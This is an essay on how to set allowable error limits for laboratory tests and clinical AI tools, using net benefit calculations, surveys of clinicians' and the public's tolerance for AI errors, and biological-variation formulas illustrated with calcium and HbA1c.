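In *Setting analytical performance specifications using HbA1c as a model measurand*, Ping Loh, Smith and Bell (2021) found that researchers had proposed widely different error limits for HbA1c. It should be an easy case for the outcome-based model, because doctors use it to diagnose diabetes and adjust treatment, with agreed cut-offs for both. Of the 18 papers they drew on, eight used simulation or another indirect outcome method. Three of those eight gave no numerical limit, and the other five allowed a coefficient of variation (CV) of anywhere from 2% to 9%.

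Most of the statistical and simulation studies set the highest allowable CV between 2% and 5%. The loosest limit came from a survey by Skeie and colleagues, who gave general practitioners in six countries a case and asked what change in HbA1c would make them alter the treatment. The researchers then calculated how imprecise a test could be and still show that such a change was real. The CV could be as high as 9% with 95% confidence, or 25% with 80% confidence.

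The two ends of the range differ mainly in how big a change has to be before it matters. When a laboratory measures the same sample twice, the results will differ by less than about 2.77 times the standard deviation 95% of the time. At an HbA1c of 7%, a CV of 2% means a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, so scatter alone can produce a difference of about 0.4 points. Experts commonly treat a change of 0.5 points as significant, which leaves a little room for natural variation in the patient. With a CV of 9%, scatter alone can produce a difference of about 1.7 points, so the test is good enough only for a doctor who would ignore any smaller change.

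The doctors surveyed also tolerated much less error when HbA1c was rising than when it was falling. This is reasonable, since missing a patient's decline is worse than missing an improvement, but it means a single test could need two limits at the same cut-off.

The allowable error also depends on what the test is for. Kilpatrick and colleagues (2023) calculated limits for beta-hydroxybutyrate, a substance that builds up in the blood during a dangerous complication of diabetes. A CV of up to 21.5% was acceptable for sorting patients into four diagnostic categories. Confirming that a patient's level had fallen by 0.5 mmol/L from 3 mmol/L during treatment required a CV below 5%, 7% or 9% for the doctor to be 99%, 95% or 90% sure, respectively.

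It is hard to say who is right about HbA1c. The statistical limits may be stricter than patients need, but doctors' answers depend partly on the tests they are used to, so a survey can turn the performance of existing tests into a requirement that looks like a clinical judgment. Simulations are open to the same objection, because an expert still has to choose the acceptable misclassification rate. One published pair of HbA1c limits corresponds to misclassifying 2% of people (the desirable level) or 3.7% (the minimum), but a separate argument is needed to connect either rate to patients' needs.

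### Setting a minimum from the decision

Test developers have a way of making that argument explicit. Lord, St John and colleagues (2019), in *Setting clinical performance specifications to develop and evaluate biomarkers for clinical use*, wrote a step-by-step guide to finding the lowest accuracy at which a new test would leave patients better off than current practice. They place the minimum where the harm from false positives and false negatives just fails to outweigh the benefit. How to find that point depends on the test's role:

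- An add-on test finds cases that existing tests miss. Its developers decide how many false alarms they would accept for each extra case found.
- A triage test rules out disease so that some patients can skip further tests. Its developers set a maximum risk of missing a case.
- A replacement test is cheaper or more convenient than the existing one. Its developers take the existing test's accuracy as the minimum.

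The same AI product could have any of these roles. Software that reads chest X-rays is an add-on if it provides a second reading after the radiologist's, a triage test if it selects which images the radiologist doesn't need to see, and a replacement if it reads them without a radiologist.

To calculate a minimum, a hospital first has to describe how it handles such patients now and where the tool would fit. It needs an estimate of how many of them have the condition. It also has to establish what follows a right or wrong result, such as a scan, an operation or a discharge, and how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. A triage test that sends patients home could be very useful with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30%. It would spare 30% of the healthy patients further tests and miss one sick patient in a thousand.

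Committees often set limits without calculating their effect on outcomes. When the UK medicines regulator set targets for rapid COVID-19 tests, it asked for a sensitivity of at least 80%, preferably 95%, and a specificity of at least 95%, preferably 99%. Those figures came from a consensus of manufacturers, health professionals and regulators. Round numbers like these are common in test specifications, and they often reflect statistical habit more than any weighing of harms.

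### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way to do the weighing with a formula:

NB = p × Se − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × w

Here p is the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition), Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The first term is the share of all patients whom the tool correctly flags. In the second term, (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) is the share it wrongly flags, and w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one true detection.

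Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests*, call the weight an exchange rate and say it is fairly easy to find by asking about ordinary medical practice. Suppose the lowest chance of cancer at which doctors would refer a patient for a scan is 5%. Of 20 patients at that risk, on average one has cancer and 19 do not. The doctors must therefore think that the benefit to the one equals the total harm to the 19, so the weight is 1/19. In general, w = t / (1 − t), where t is the lowest probability at which they would act.

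A law firm might calculate the weight, w, from dollar amounts. Suppose an AI tool flags contracts for a lawyer to read. Reading one costs $200, and a missed harmful clause costs the client $10,000. Each correct flag then saves $9,800 and each false alarm wastes $200, so w is 1/49. In medicine, people have to compare a missed cancer with an unnecessary scan, and they may disagree about the weight.

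### A worked example: AI triage

A hypothetical AI tool decides which patients with a persistent symptom to refer for a specialist scan. Of every 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, so p is 10%. The weight is 1/19. Doctors currently make this decision with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 60%.

The doctors find 85 of the 100 cases and refer 360 of the 900 healthy patients. Their net benefit is 0.10 × 0.85 − 0.90 × 0.40 × 1/19, or 0.066. This is as good as finding 66 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

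Current practice has a net benefit of 0.066. Before using this as the standard for the AI, the hospital should check that it is higher than the net benefit of two policies that need no skill. Referring no one has a net benefit of 0, and referring everyone has one of 0.053. Current practice beats both, so the AI has to reach 0.066.

If the AI's specificity is 70%, it refers 270 healthy patients instead of 360 and needs a sensitivity of about 80% to match the doctors. If its specificity is 50%, it refers 450 healthy patients and needs a sensitivity of about 90%. Each 10-point drop in specificity requires about 5 more points of sensitivity. These combinations form a line that separates acceptable tools from unacceptable ones, and a vendor's claim that a tool is "90% accurate" doesn't show which side the tool is on.

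Some hospitals would reject part of that line. At 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the AI misses 20 cases per 1,000 patients where the doctors miss 15, but 90 fewer healthy people get a scan. Under the formula, the avoided scans roughly offset the five additional missed cases. A hospital that disagrees can add the kind of safety limit that Lord and colleagues recommend for triage tests. If it refuses to miss more cases than it does now, the AI needs a sensitivity of at least 85%, however good its specificity is.

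Now suppose the hospital uses the same tool in general practice, where only 2% of patients with the symptom have the disease. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the doctors find 17 of the 20 cases in every 1,000 patients and refer 392 healthy people. At 19 false alarms to one detection, the harm from those referrals equals the benefit of more than 20 detections, so current practice does more harm than good. Only about 4% of the people the doctors refer have the disease, which is below the 5% risk at which a scan was worthwhile. Referring no one would be better, so the AI has to beat that policy instead.

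| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of referring no one | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit of referring everyone | 0.053 | −0.032 |
| Net benefit of current practice | 0.066 | −0.004 |
| Sensitivity the AI needs if specificity is 70% | 80% | 77% |
| Sensitivity the AI needs if specificity is 50% | 90% | Impossible |

With a specificity of 50%, even an AI that found every case would do more harm than good, because it would refer 490 healthy people to find 20 sick ones. Unless specificity exceeds about 61%, no level of sensitivity is enough for the AI to do more good than harm. If the hospital compared the AI only with its doctors, it would accept a tool with 70% specificity and 59% sensitivity, which is better than current practice but worse than doing nothing.

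The answer also changes with the weight. Suppose the disease is deadlier and the hospital sets w at 1/49, with prevalence back at 10%. Referring everyone now has a higher net benefit than the doctors' decisions, and an AI with 70% specificity needs a sensitivity of 87% instead of 80%. Vickers and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over a range of weights in a graph called a decision curve. If a tool has the highest net benefit across the range that reasonable people would defend, they don't need to agree on one weight.

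### From decisions to outcomes

The formula gives every true detection the same benefit, but patients gain from a detection only if something useful follows. A more accurate test won't help if doctors order it for the wrong patients, or if no effective treatment exists. A less accurate test can be better for patients if its result arrives sooner. In a remote clinic, a rough result on the spot may save someone who would never have come back for a precise one. Specialists disagree about how much accuracy to give up for speed. David Sacks of the US National Institutes of Health told Paxton that an accurate glucose result in ten minutes is better than an inaccurate one in two minutes. He was talking about intensive care, where a better analyser could be at hand.

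Most simulations also assume that doctors follow cut-offs mechanically. In practice, a doctor who sees a result just above a cut-off looks at the rest of the case and may repeat the test before acting. Simulations therefore probably overstate the harm from small errors. Missing diabetes in someone whose HbA1c is 6.6%, just above the diagnostic cut-off of 6.5%, also matters less than missing it at 7.2%, where treatment is more likely to help. Researchers could report minor, moderate and major misclassifications separately, as Karon and colleagues did with insulin doses.

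Another remedy is to study what doctors do in practice. Hyohdoh and colleagues (2021) analysed 65 million laboratory results from 99,000 patients to find the values at which doctors ordered a repeat test or started a drug. A hospital could use its own records to see how doctors respond to an AI tool's recommendations. But doctors can discount a borderline result only if they can see that it is borderline. If a tool reports only "refer" or "do not refer", without a score, they cannot tell which results are borderline, and the simulation's assumption may be closer to the truth. Where doctors do review each recommendation, the sensitivity and specificity in the formula should be those of the doctor and the tool together.

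### Limits that do not transfer

An outcome-based limit holds for the patients and treatment it was set for. The triage example shows how much prevalence alone can change the limit when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they often change too. Where a disease is more common, studies tend to find higher sensitivity and lower specificity, because the mix of mild and severe cases is different. A hospital that borrows a limit from elsewhere may therefore misjudge both how many of its patients are ill and how well the tool detects them.

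Limits also go out of date when treatment changes. By the time Karon and colleagues published their figures for tight glycaemic control, two US professional bodies had already raised the recommended range for intensive care from 80–110 to 140–180 mg/dL. Similarly, US experts set an allowable total error of 12% for LDL cholesterol when the treatment thresholds were 2.6 mmol/L and above, but European guidelines now set a target of less than 1.4 mmol/L for the patients at highest risk. In a later simulation, up to 10% of people fell into the wrong risk group under the old error limits.

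Researchers have only recently applied this kind of analysis to AI. *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Mikkelsen, 2026) uses it to decide when a hospital should adopt a particular software correction. Some clinical AI systems search medical records by turning text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and comparing them. The correction adjusts those numbers without retraining the system. It improved the search in six of the configurations Mikkelsen tested and worsened it in seven.

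Mikkelsen compared three policies: never applying the correction, applying it everywhere, and testing each system first. Applying it everywhere was worthwhile only if a system had at least a 50% chance of benefiting. This threshold ranged from 32% to 70% depending on the correction's settings. Lord's method gives a minimum accuracy instead of a minimum probability of benefit, but both thresholds mark the point where expected good equals expected harm.

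A hospital could calculate the threshold more easily than use it, because no one had tested any of 55 published systems with the correction, and so it could not look up the chance that its own system would benefit. Benchmark results were also an unreliable guide. One configuration that did worse on the benchmark did better in all four tests on notes from two US academic hospitals. Mikkelsen concludes that hospitals need to measure the effect on their own records when they can't establish it reliably in another way. A small sample is not enough for this, since the local test correctly ruled out only 33% of the systems that would not benefit when it used 10 documents, compared with 97% when it used 75.

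## How much error professionals and the public say they accept

Every outcome-based limit requires somebody to make a value judgement about the acceptable misclassification rate or the exchange rate for net benefit. The right choice may differ between hospitals. For example, a hospital with few scanners has more reason to avoid unnecessary referrals. Researchers have mostly tried to find the right values by asking people, usually doctors.

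### The Swedish survey

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) surveyed the public as well as physicians. In spring 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults from the general population in Sweden. Roughly 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied.

The questionnaire described three cases: deciding which patients with chest pain need emergency care, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It also described how well humans now perform in each case. Respondents then gave the largest number of patients an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

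In the chest pain case, a nurse refers 84 of 100 true emergencies. The physicians wanted an AI to refer 95 of them, and the public wanted all 100. The public's figure is presumably a median, since a mean could be 100 only if nobody accepted a single miss. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need emergency care. Both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50 (a specificity of 50%). They also wanted the AI to outperform humans in the other two cases.

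Arvidsson and colleagues say many existing systems fall short of these demands. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that AI tools rated between 2% and 17% of cases as less urgent than they were. Those figures are shares of all cases assessed, not only of true emergencies, so they can't be compared directly with the Swedish limits.

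### Why zero misses cannot be the whole limit

In *AI must outperform physicians*, a University of Gothenburg statement about the survey, Arvidsson points out that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it can simply call everyone sick. Such an AI would be useless, with 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity. A limit on missed cases therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

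The Swedish public gave both limits, but a tool may be unable to meet both at once. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested an AI that looks for heart attacks. At a setting that found 97.6% of them, the AI could rule out a heart attack in only 14% of 5,031 patients, which works out to a specificity of about 17%. Combining it with a blood test for heart damage raised the share ruled out to 33%. To catch the remaining heart attacks with the ECG alone, doctors would have to use a more cautious setting, which would rule out a heart attack in even fewer patients.

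In the net benefit formula, refusing to accept any miss gives false alarms a weight of zero, so no number of them can outweigh one missed case and the best policy is always to refer everyone. The Swedish public evidently doesn't believe this, since it also asked for fewer unnecessary referrals. It would also be impossible to verify that a tool met a limit of zero, because a tool that found all 300 emergencies in a test could still miss about 1% of emergencies in use. Zero misses is a reasonable goal for developers, but a hospital can't enforce it as a requirement.

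### Missed cardiac events

Emergency physicians were debating acceptable miss rates before AI was an issue. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 1,029 clinicians in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They asked what 30-day risk of a major adverse cardiac event (death, heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart) would be acceptable for patients who go home after an emergency department has checked their chest pain. Forty percent of the clinicians accepted a risk of 1% or more, and 55% accepted 0.5% or more. The researchers concluded that clinicians may expect a sensitivity of at least 99%.

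That conclusion switches from one measure to another. The risk to patients sent home is the share of those patients who have an emergency, whereas sensitivity is the share of emergencies that are caught. Suppose 10% of people with chest pain have an emergency. An AI that only just met the Swedish physicians' limits would send home 455 of every 1,000 patients, and 5 of them would have an emergency, or 1.1%. With a sensitivity of 99%, the risk would be 0.2%. The Swedish physicians, who allowed 5 misses in 100 emergencies, may therefore be about as cautious as an emergency physician who accepts a 1% risk.

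In a 2018 guideline, the American College of Emergency Physicians set the acceptable miss rate for major adverse cardiac events at 1% to 2%. Alley and Mahler (2015) trace the 2% figure to a calculation by Kline and colleagues, who looked for the point at which further testing does at least as much harm as good. Many clinicians want a much lower rate. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, put Than's question to 509 people at a conference shortly before the guideline appeared. They found that 47% would accept only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and 29% accepted 1% to 2%. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey at the same conference three years after the guideline. The results from 126 respondents were almost the same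 as before, at 50% and 31%.

Such a low tolerance can hurt patients, because those who aren't sent home are usually admitted to the hospital. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable adverse event that contributes to their death. If a hospital admitted 10,000 people with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a cardiac event within a month, about 10 would have one and, at the cited rate, about 61 would suffer a preventable event that contributed to their death. The real number of these deaths would probably be much lower, since people with low-risk chest pain are healthier than most inpatients and leave sooner. But it would have to be about a sixth of that to equal the number of cardiac events, many of which are not deaths.

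In the United States, missed heart attacks lead to more malpractice claims than any other condition, so the error rate a doctor says is acceptable may reflect the risk of a lawsuit as well as the risk to the patient.

The definition of a cardiac event may also have made respondents' answers stricter. Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019), in *Time to Move On*, describe a man whose cardiologist schedules him for a procedure the following week to widen his arteries. Most doctors would call that good care. If an emergency department sends the same man home and he has the same procedure a week later, researchers count it as a missed event. In one study that Samuels and colleagues cite, 58% of events were procedures of this kind. Respondents who imagined a death may have chosen a lower limit than they would have for a planned procedure.

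### What specialists ask of AI

Staff at a Copenhagen radiology department said they would accept, on average, an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI in reporting on knee osteoarthritis. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the poll, held at a morning meeting in February 2022 after the department's new AI tool for knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. Radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators answered on a phone app, first about humans and then about AI.

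The poll counted only 44 answers, all from one department, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers also excluded one person who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would make the averages about 11.7% and 8.4%, shrinking the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. Individual answers also varied widely, and the standard deviation for AI was 8.8 points, larger than the average of 6.8%. The poll is reasonable evidence that these colleagues held AI to a stricter standard, but weak evidence for any particular limit. In an earlier test, the tool had a 13% error rate, within the 10% to 14% found for human readers, so it would have failed a 6.8% limit despite performing about as well as people.

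Australian dermatologists set an even higher standard. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with 122 replies, a response rate of 16%. For a tool that helps dermatologists with diagnosis, 52% wanted AI to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, a standard that nearly all dermatologists would fail. Only 38% wanted the same of a tool that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. A lower standard for the screening tool can make sense because non-specialists may gain a lot from AI that knows too little to help a dermatologist much, although they are less likely to notice its mistakes.

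*Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* (Chu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of 161 radiologists, most of whom wanted AI to have a minimum sensitivity of 90% or 95%. Radiologists' own sensitivity ranges from 74% to 96% in published studies. Chu and colleagues think a tool that fell short of these expectations could still improve radiologists' work.

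### Should AI meet a stricter limit than people?

One reason to hold AI to a stricter limit is that it repeats its errors at scale. A doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, but an AI's affects patients in every hospital that uses it. Defenders of equal limits can reply that consistency also has advantages. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that AI doesn't tire and that most approved tools give the same answer to the same image every time. Once someone finds a fault, the developer can correct it everywhere. But someone has to find it first, and a lower average error rate doesn't ensure that. An AI that is wrong about 3% of patients overall could be wrong about most of those with one rare condition. Separate limits for different groups of patients would address this more directly.

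AI can also make mistakes that a trained person would not. The Copenhagen team found no obvious reason for their tool's first error and were surprised by how sceptical it made them. Doctors know roughly where their colleagues go wrong and can check those places, but they don't have that experience with a new AI. But unfamiliar errors can be useful when a person and an AI read the same scan, since each may catch what the other misses. This benefit is lost when the AI works alone, so a stricter limit on its errors is easier to defend in that case.

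Accountability also matters, because after an AI error a patient may not know whether to blame the doctor, the hospital or the vendor. Ploug (2021) found that the Danish public's highest priority for AI in health care was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. Explainability and testing for discrimination came next, so accuracy was not in the top three. A stricter limit would reduce the number of errors but would not settle who is responsible for them.

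The main argument for equal limits is that a stricter limit for AI can keep patients from getting better care. Suppose an AI finds 92 of 100 chest pain emergencies and refers 50 of 100 other patients unnecessarily. It outperforms the Swedish nurse on both counts but fails both the physicians' and the public's limits. If the hospital keeps its present system instead, it will miss 8 more of every 100 emergencies. Supporters of strict limits can answer that the 92 comes from a test and that the AI may do worse in daily use. This justifies a safety margin, but the hospital should state how large the margin is and reduce it as evidence from real patients comes in.

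Staff shortages strengthen the case for tolerating AI errors. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that slightly worse accuracy might be acceptable if AI handles simple, low-risk scans and leaves radiologists free for difficult ones. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* likewise notes that even modest accuracy can ease workloads and widen access to care. If a patient would otherwise wait months, the hospital should compare the AI with that wait, not with a prompt reading by a radiologist. But an inaccurate tool may not save much time, since radiologists have to check every false alarm. A hospital could also use the shortage as an excuse to keep a low standard indefinitely.

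On balance, a blanket rule that AI must make fewer errors than people seems hard to justify. The worries behind it are real, but most of them are reasons for specific protections, such as error limits for each patient group and a named person responsible for errors.

### What stated preferences can support

The Swedish answers may depend on the benchmark that respondents saw. People who read that a nurse finds 84 of 100 emergencies may start from 84 and adjust upwards, a tendency called anchoring. If they had read 60 instead, they might have accepted 80. If anchoring did affect the answers, the survey is better evidence that people want AI to improve on current care than that they want exactly 95%.

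Leaving out the benchmark is also a problem, because people may not know how often errors happen now. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, found that family doctors wanted a miss rate of between 0.1% and 1% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. They also overestimated current performance. One Dutch study that included out-of-hours clinics had found a miss rate of 8.2%.

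How a question is asked also affects the answer. Samuels and colleagues suspect that the word "missed" made clinicians think of bad practice and lawsuits. In the pancreatic cancer survey, only 17% of radiologists called a tool useful if it raised 20 false alarms per 100 healthy patients. Yet when they ranked whole tools, the one they ranked highest had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 75%, or 25 false alarms per 100. They were much more tolerant of false alarms when they could see what they would get in return. *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events* (Chen, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) set out to study such effects directly by examining how the presentation of risks affects patients' choice between admission and going home.

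A survey could make the trade-off explicit by asking people to choose between two tools. Tool A misses 5 of every 100 chest pain emergencies and refers 50 of every 100 other patients. Tool B misses 2 and refers 80. If 10% of patients have an emergency, B finds 3 more emergencies per 1,000 patients and makes 270 more unnecessary referrals, or 90 for each extra emergency. Anyone who prefers B judges a missed emergency to be at least 90 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. From several such choices, researchers could estimate the exchange rate that net benefit requires. They can't estimate it from the Swedish answers because respondents could ask for improvement on both kinds of error.

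Who answers these surveys also matters. Most of them asked clinicians or hospital staff, and even a random sample of the public will include few people whom a diagnostic error has seriously harmed. Someone whose heart attack a nurse missed might choose tool B, while someone who caught an infection during an unnecessary hospital stay might choose tool A. The second group is especially easy to overlook, since many of them never learn that they could safely have gone home. A hospital that wants to base a limit on preferences should seek out both groups and show them the same choices it shows its doctors.

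## Limits based on natural variation

The variation-based model derives the limit from how much a substance varies in healthy people, so no one has to say how much harm or risk they would accept.

### Two kinds of variation

Hormones keep a healthy person's blood calcium close to a set point, around which it fluctuates slightly. Within-subject variation (CVI) is the size of these fluctuations, expressed as a coefficient of variation. Set points differ slightly between healthy people, and between-subject variation (CVG) is the spread of those set points.

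*Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data* (Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) gives a CVI of 1.8% and a CVG of 2.7% for calcium. If a woman's set point is 2.40 mmol/L, her true level will stay within about 0.09 mmol/L of it 95% of the time. To estimate these figures, researchers usually take blood from healthy volunteers every two to four weeks, measure each sample more than once, and subtract the analyser's scatter. One sample from a randomly chosen healthy person reflects variation both within and between people, so the total variation across the population is √(CVI² + CVG²), or 3.2% for calcium.

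### The limit on imprecision

The oldest variation-based limit, which Cotlove and colleagues proposed in 1970, allows an analyser half as much scatter as the patient has:

CVA ≤ 0.5 × CVI

CVA is the analyser's own coefficient of variation. When two independent sources of scatter combine, their squares add, so a doctor who follows one patient over time sees a total scatter of √(CVI² + CVA²). If CVA is exactly half of CVI, the total is

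√(CVI² + 0.25 × CVI²) = CVI × √1.25 ≈ 1.12 × CVI

An analyser at the limit adds about 12% to the scatter that the patient's own body produces. For calcium, the limit is 0.9%. With a perfect analyser, the woman's calcium results would vary by 1.8%, and with one at the limit they would vary by 2.0%, a difference that would hardly change how a doctor reads them. If the analyser's scatter were as large as her own, the total would be 41% larger than hers alone.

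The specialists who endorsed this approach in 1976 based the limit on CVI alone for tests on an individual patient. For screening, where the aim is to find unusual people in a population, they allowed error of up to half the population's total variation. For calcium, this raises the limit from 0.9% to 1.6%.

### The limit on bias

Laboratories usually print a reference interval, or normal range, beside each result. International guidelines recommend testing at least 120 healthy people to establish one. With 120 people, chance still leaves each end of the interval uncertain by about a quarter of the population's standard deviation.

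Hyltoft Petersen, Fraser and colleagues, in *Combination of analytical quality specifications based on biological within- and between-subject variation*, explain how Gowans and colleagues turned that uncertainty into an error limit in 1988. Gowans's team wanted all the laboratories in a region to share one reference interval, so that a result would mean the same thing in every hospital. They reasoned that if a laboratory's bias is no larger than the uncertainty the guidelines already tolerate, the shared interval serves it as well as one it could establish for itself. This gives

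|bias| ≤ 0.25 × √(CVI² + CVG²)

For calcium, the limit is a quarter of 3.2%, or 0.8%. Normally, 2.5% of healthy people have results above the interval's upper end. An analyser that reads 0.8% too high raises that share to about 4.4%, just under the 4.6% that Gowans and colleagues were willing to accept. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this ceiling is an expert opinion about misclassification. The bias limit therefore belongs partly to the outcome-based model, even though laboratories calculate it from biological data.

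### Total error, worked for calcium

In 1993 Fraser and Hyltoft Petersen proposed a formula for the allowable total error in proficiency testing. It adds the two limits together:

TEa = 1.65 × 0.5 × CVI + 0.25 × √(CVI² + CVG²)

The factor 1.65 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above the average. If an analyser has the maximum allowed imprecision and bias, 95% of its results will fall within the limit. For calcium, the formula gives 1.65 × 0.9% + 0.8%, or 2.3%. If the true value is 2.40 mmol/L, the limit allows a single result to be off by about 0.055 mmol/L.

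Fraser and colleagues later added a stricter and a looser level by changing the factors. The optimal level halves the desirable limits, and the minimum level raises them by half.

| Calcium | Optimal | Desirable | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Allowable total error | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Scatter the analyser adds to the patient's own | 3% | 12% | 25% |

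The limits differ greatly between substances. Sodium varies by about 1% within a person, so the desirable limit on an analyser's CV is about 0.5%. Creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from muscle, varies by 23%, so its limit is nearly 12%.

### Objections to the formulas

The factors are conventions. Sandberg and colleagues call the 12% figure arbitrary and suggest that specialists may have picked 0.5 because it is a "nice and easy" number. Nobody has shown that patients do worse when an analyser adds 15% to the natural scatter in their results instead of 12%.

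Oosterhuis, Bayat and Armbruster raise a more technical objection in *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*. They argue that the sum adds two mutually exclusive maximums, because the limits on bias and imprecision each assume that the other error is zero. In the original model of Gowans and colleagues, the allowable bias falls as imprecision rises, so a calcium analyser with the full 0.9% of imprecision could have a bias of only about 0.6%, instead of 0.8%.

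The sum is more misleading when nearly all of a laboratory's error is of one kind. Suppose a calcium analyser has almost no scatter but always reads 2.2% too high. It would pass every proficiency sample under a total limit of 2.3%, although its bias is almost three times the bias limit. About 10% of healthy people would then have a result above the reference interval, four times the normal share.

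The two terms also come from different uses of a test. The imprecision limit is for following one patient over time, where differences between people don't matter, and the bias limit is for comparing a patient with the healthy population. For creatine kinase, the conventional formula allows a total error of about 30%. Oosterhuis and colleagues compare this with a monitoring model that uses only CVI and allows between 7.5% and 18.8%, depending on how much of the error is scatter. They caution that the two models are not strictly comparable.

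The researchers who proposed the formula later came to doubt it. In 2002 Hyltoft Petersen, Fraser and colleagues wrote that it "may have introduced more problems than solutions". In a personal communication that Sandberg and colleagues published in 2024, Fraser called the concepts behind allowable total error "outdated". One of his reasons was that CVG, and therefore the allowable bias, depends on which population researchers study. The calcium data support his point. The 95% confidence interval for CVG runs from 1.1% to 5.0%, which puts the bias limit anywhere between 0.5% and 1.3%. The estimate of CVI is much more precise, with an interval of 1.7% to 2.3%.

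### Total error or measurement uncertainty

Fraser prefers to eliminate bias and limit measurement uncertainty instead. Total error describes how far a result may fall from the true value, while measurement uncertainty describes the range around the result in which the true value probably lies. A laboratory first corrects any bias it can find, then combines the remaining scatter with the uncertainty of the correction by adding their squares.

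The corresponding limit uses only within-subject variation (CVI). The standard uncertainty may be at most 0.5 × CVI. Laboratories usually double the standard uncertainty to cover about 95% of cases, so the allowable expanded uncertainty equals CVI, which is 1.8% for calcium. For a patient's result of 2.40 mmol/L, the laboratory should be able to say that the true value is probably between 2.36 and 2.44 mmol/L.

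James Westgard, who introduced total error to laboratories with two colleagues in 1974, defends it as the more practical method. Westgard and Westgard (2024), in *Theory versus Practice in Analytical Quality Specifications*, reply that the criticism applies to Fraser and Hyltoft Petersen's formula for setting limits, not to adding up the bias and scatter that a laboratory has observed in its own analyser. Both kinds of error affect the patient's result, so the laboratory needs to know their combined size. The Westgards also point out that bias persists in practice, and that the European specialists who want to eliminate it still publish a limit for it.

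The Westgards cite an Italian survey as evidence that laboratories find total error more useful. Among laboratories that had used performance specifications, 47% had used them for total error and 18% for measurement uncertainty. Of all the laboratories that replied, 73% had never calculated their measurement uncertainty, but the Italian researchers explain that few Italian laboratories have the type of accreditation that requires it. The survey shows what laboratories are used to, so it is weak evidence about which limit is better for patients.

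Oosterhuis and colleagues, writing for a European task group, conclude that total error and measurement uncertainty are complementary methods. Total error suits proficiency testing, where the organisers know the target value, while measurement uncertainty suits patients' results, where nobody knows the true value. The same division would work for AI. An evaluator with an answer key can count errors, but a lawyer reading an AI's estimate of damages has no answer key and needs a range.

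### Where the model applies

Limits based on natural variation suit only some tests. In *Criteria for assigning laboratory measurands to models for analytical performance specifications*, Ceriotti, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues propose two conditions: the substance must have a stable level in the body, and the test must not have a central role in a specific medical decision. Sodium, calcium and creatinine meet both. HbA1c and cardiac troponin, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks, do not, because doctors act on agreed cut-offs and specialists can study what happens when a result falls on the wrong side. Haemoglobin needs an outcome-based limit when doctors use a cut-off to diagnose anaemia, but a variation-based limit is suitable when they follow one patient's level over time.

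The model also needs good data. EFLM launched a free database of biological variation in 2019, and by March 2024 it held more than 3,060 data sets from 581 studies. Reviewers grade each study from A to D against a 14-item checklist and exclude D-graded studies from the pooled estimates. For calcium, only 20 of the 65 available data sets went into the estimate of CVI. The database had pooled estimates for 185 substances, and it calculates the limits automatically.

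Those estimates come from healthy adults. Someone with kidney disease may have a less stable calcium level, so a hospital that serves many such patients cannot assume the published figures fit them.

### What would count as natural variation for AI

To apply this model to an AI tool, a hospital or law firm has to decide what takes the place of CVI. One candidate is the inconsistency of a single expert. A radiologist who measures the same tumour on the same scan twice, a month apart, will usually get slightly different answers. This inconsistency corresponds to the analyser's imprecision, because the radiologist is doing the measuring and the scan has not changed. It is not within-subject variation, even though it occurs within one person. Any variation in an AI's answers when it runs twice on the same case also corresponds to imprecision. If the hospital limits the AI to half the radiologist's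 inconsistency, it is requiring the AI to be more consistent than a person, which is a comparison with current performance.

Disagreement between experts is the kind of natural variation that researchers use most, because it is easy to measure. Several experts judge the same cases, and the researchers calculate how far apart the judgments are. Some of the disagreement comes from lasting habits, such as one oncologist always drawing a wider margin around a tumour than another, and some comes from slips and lapses of attention.

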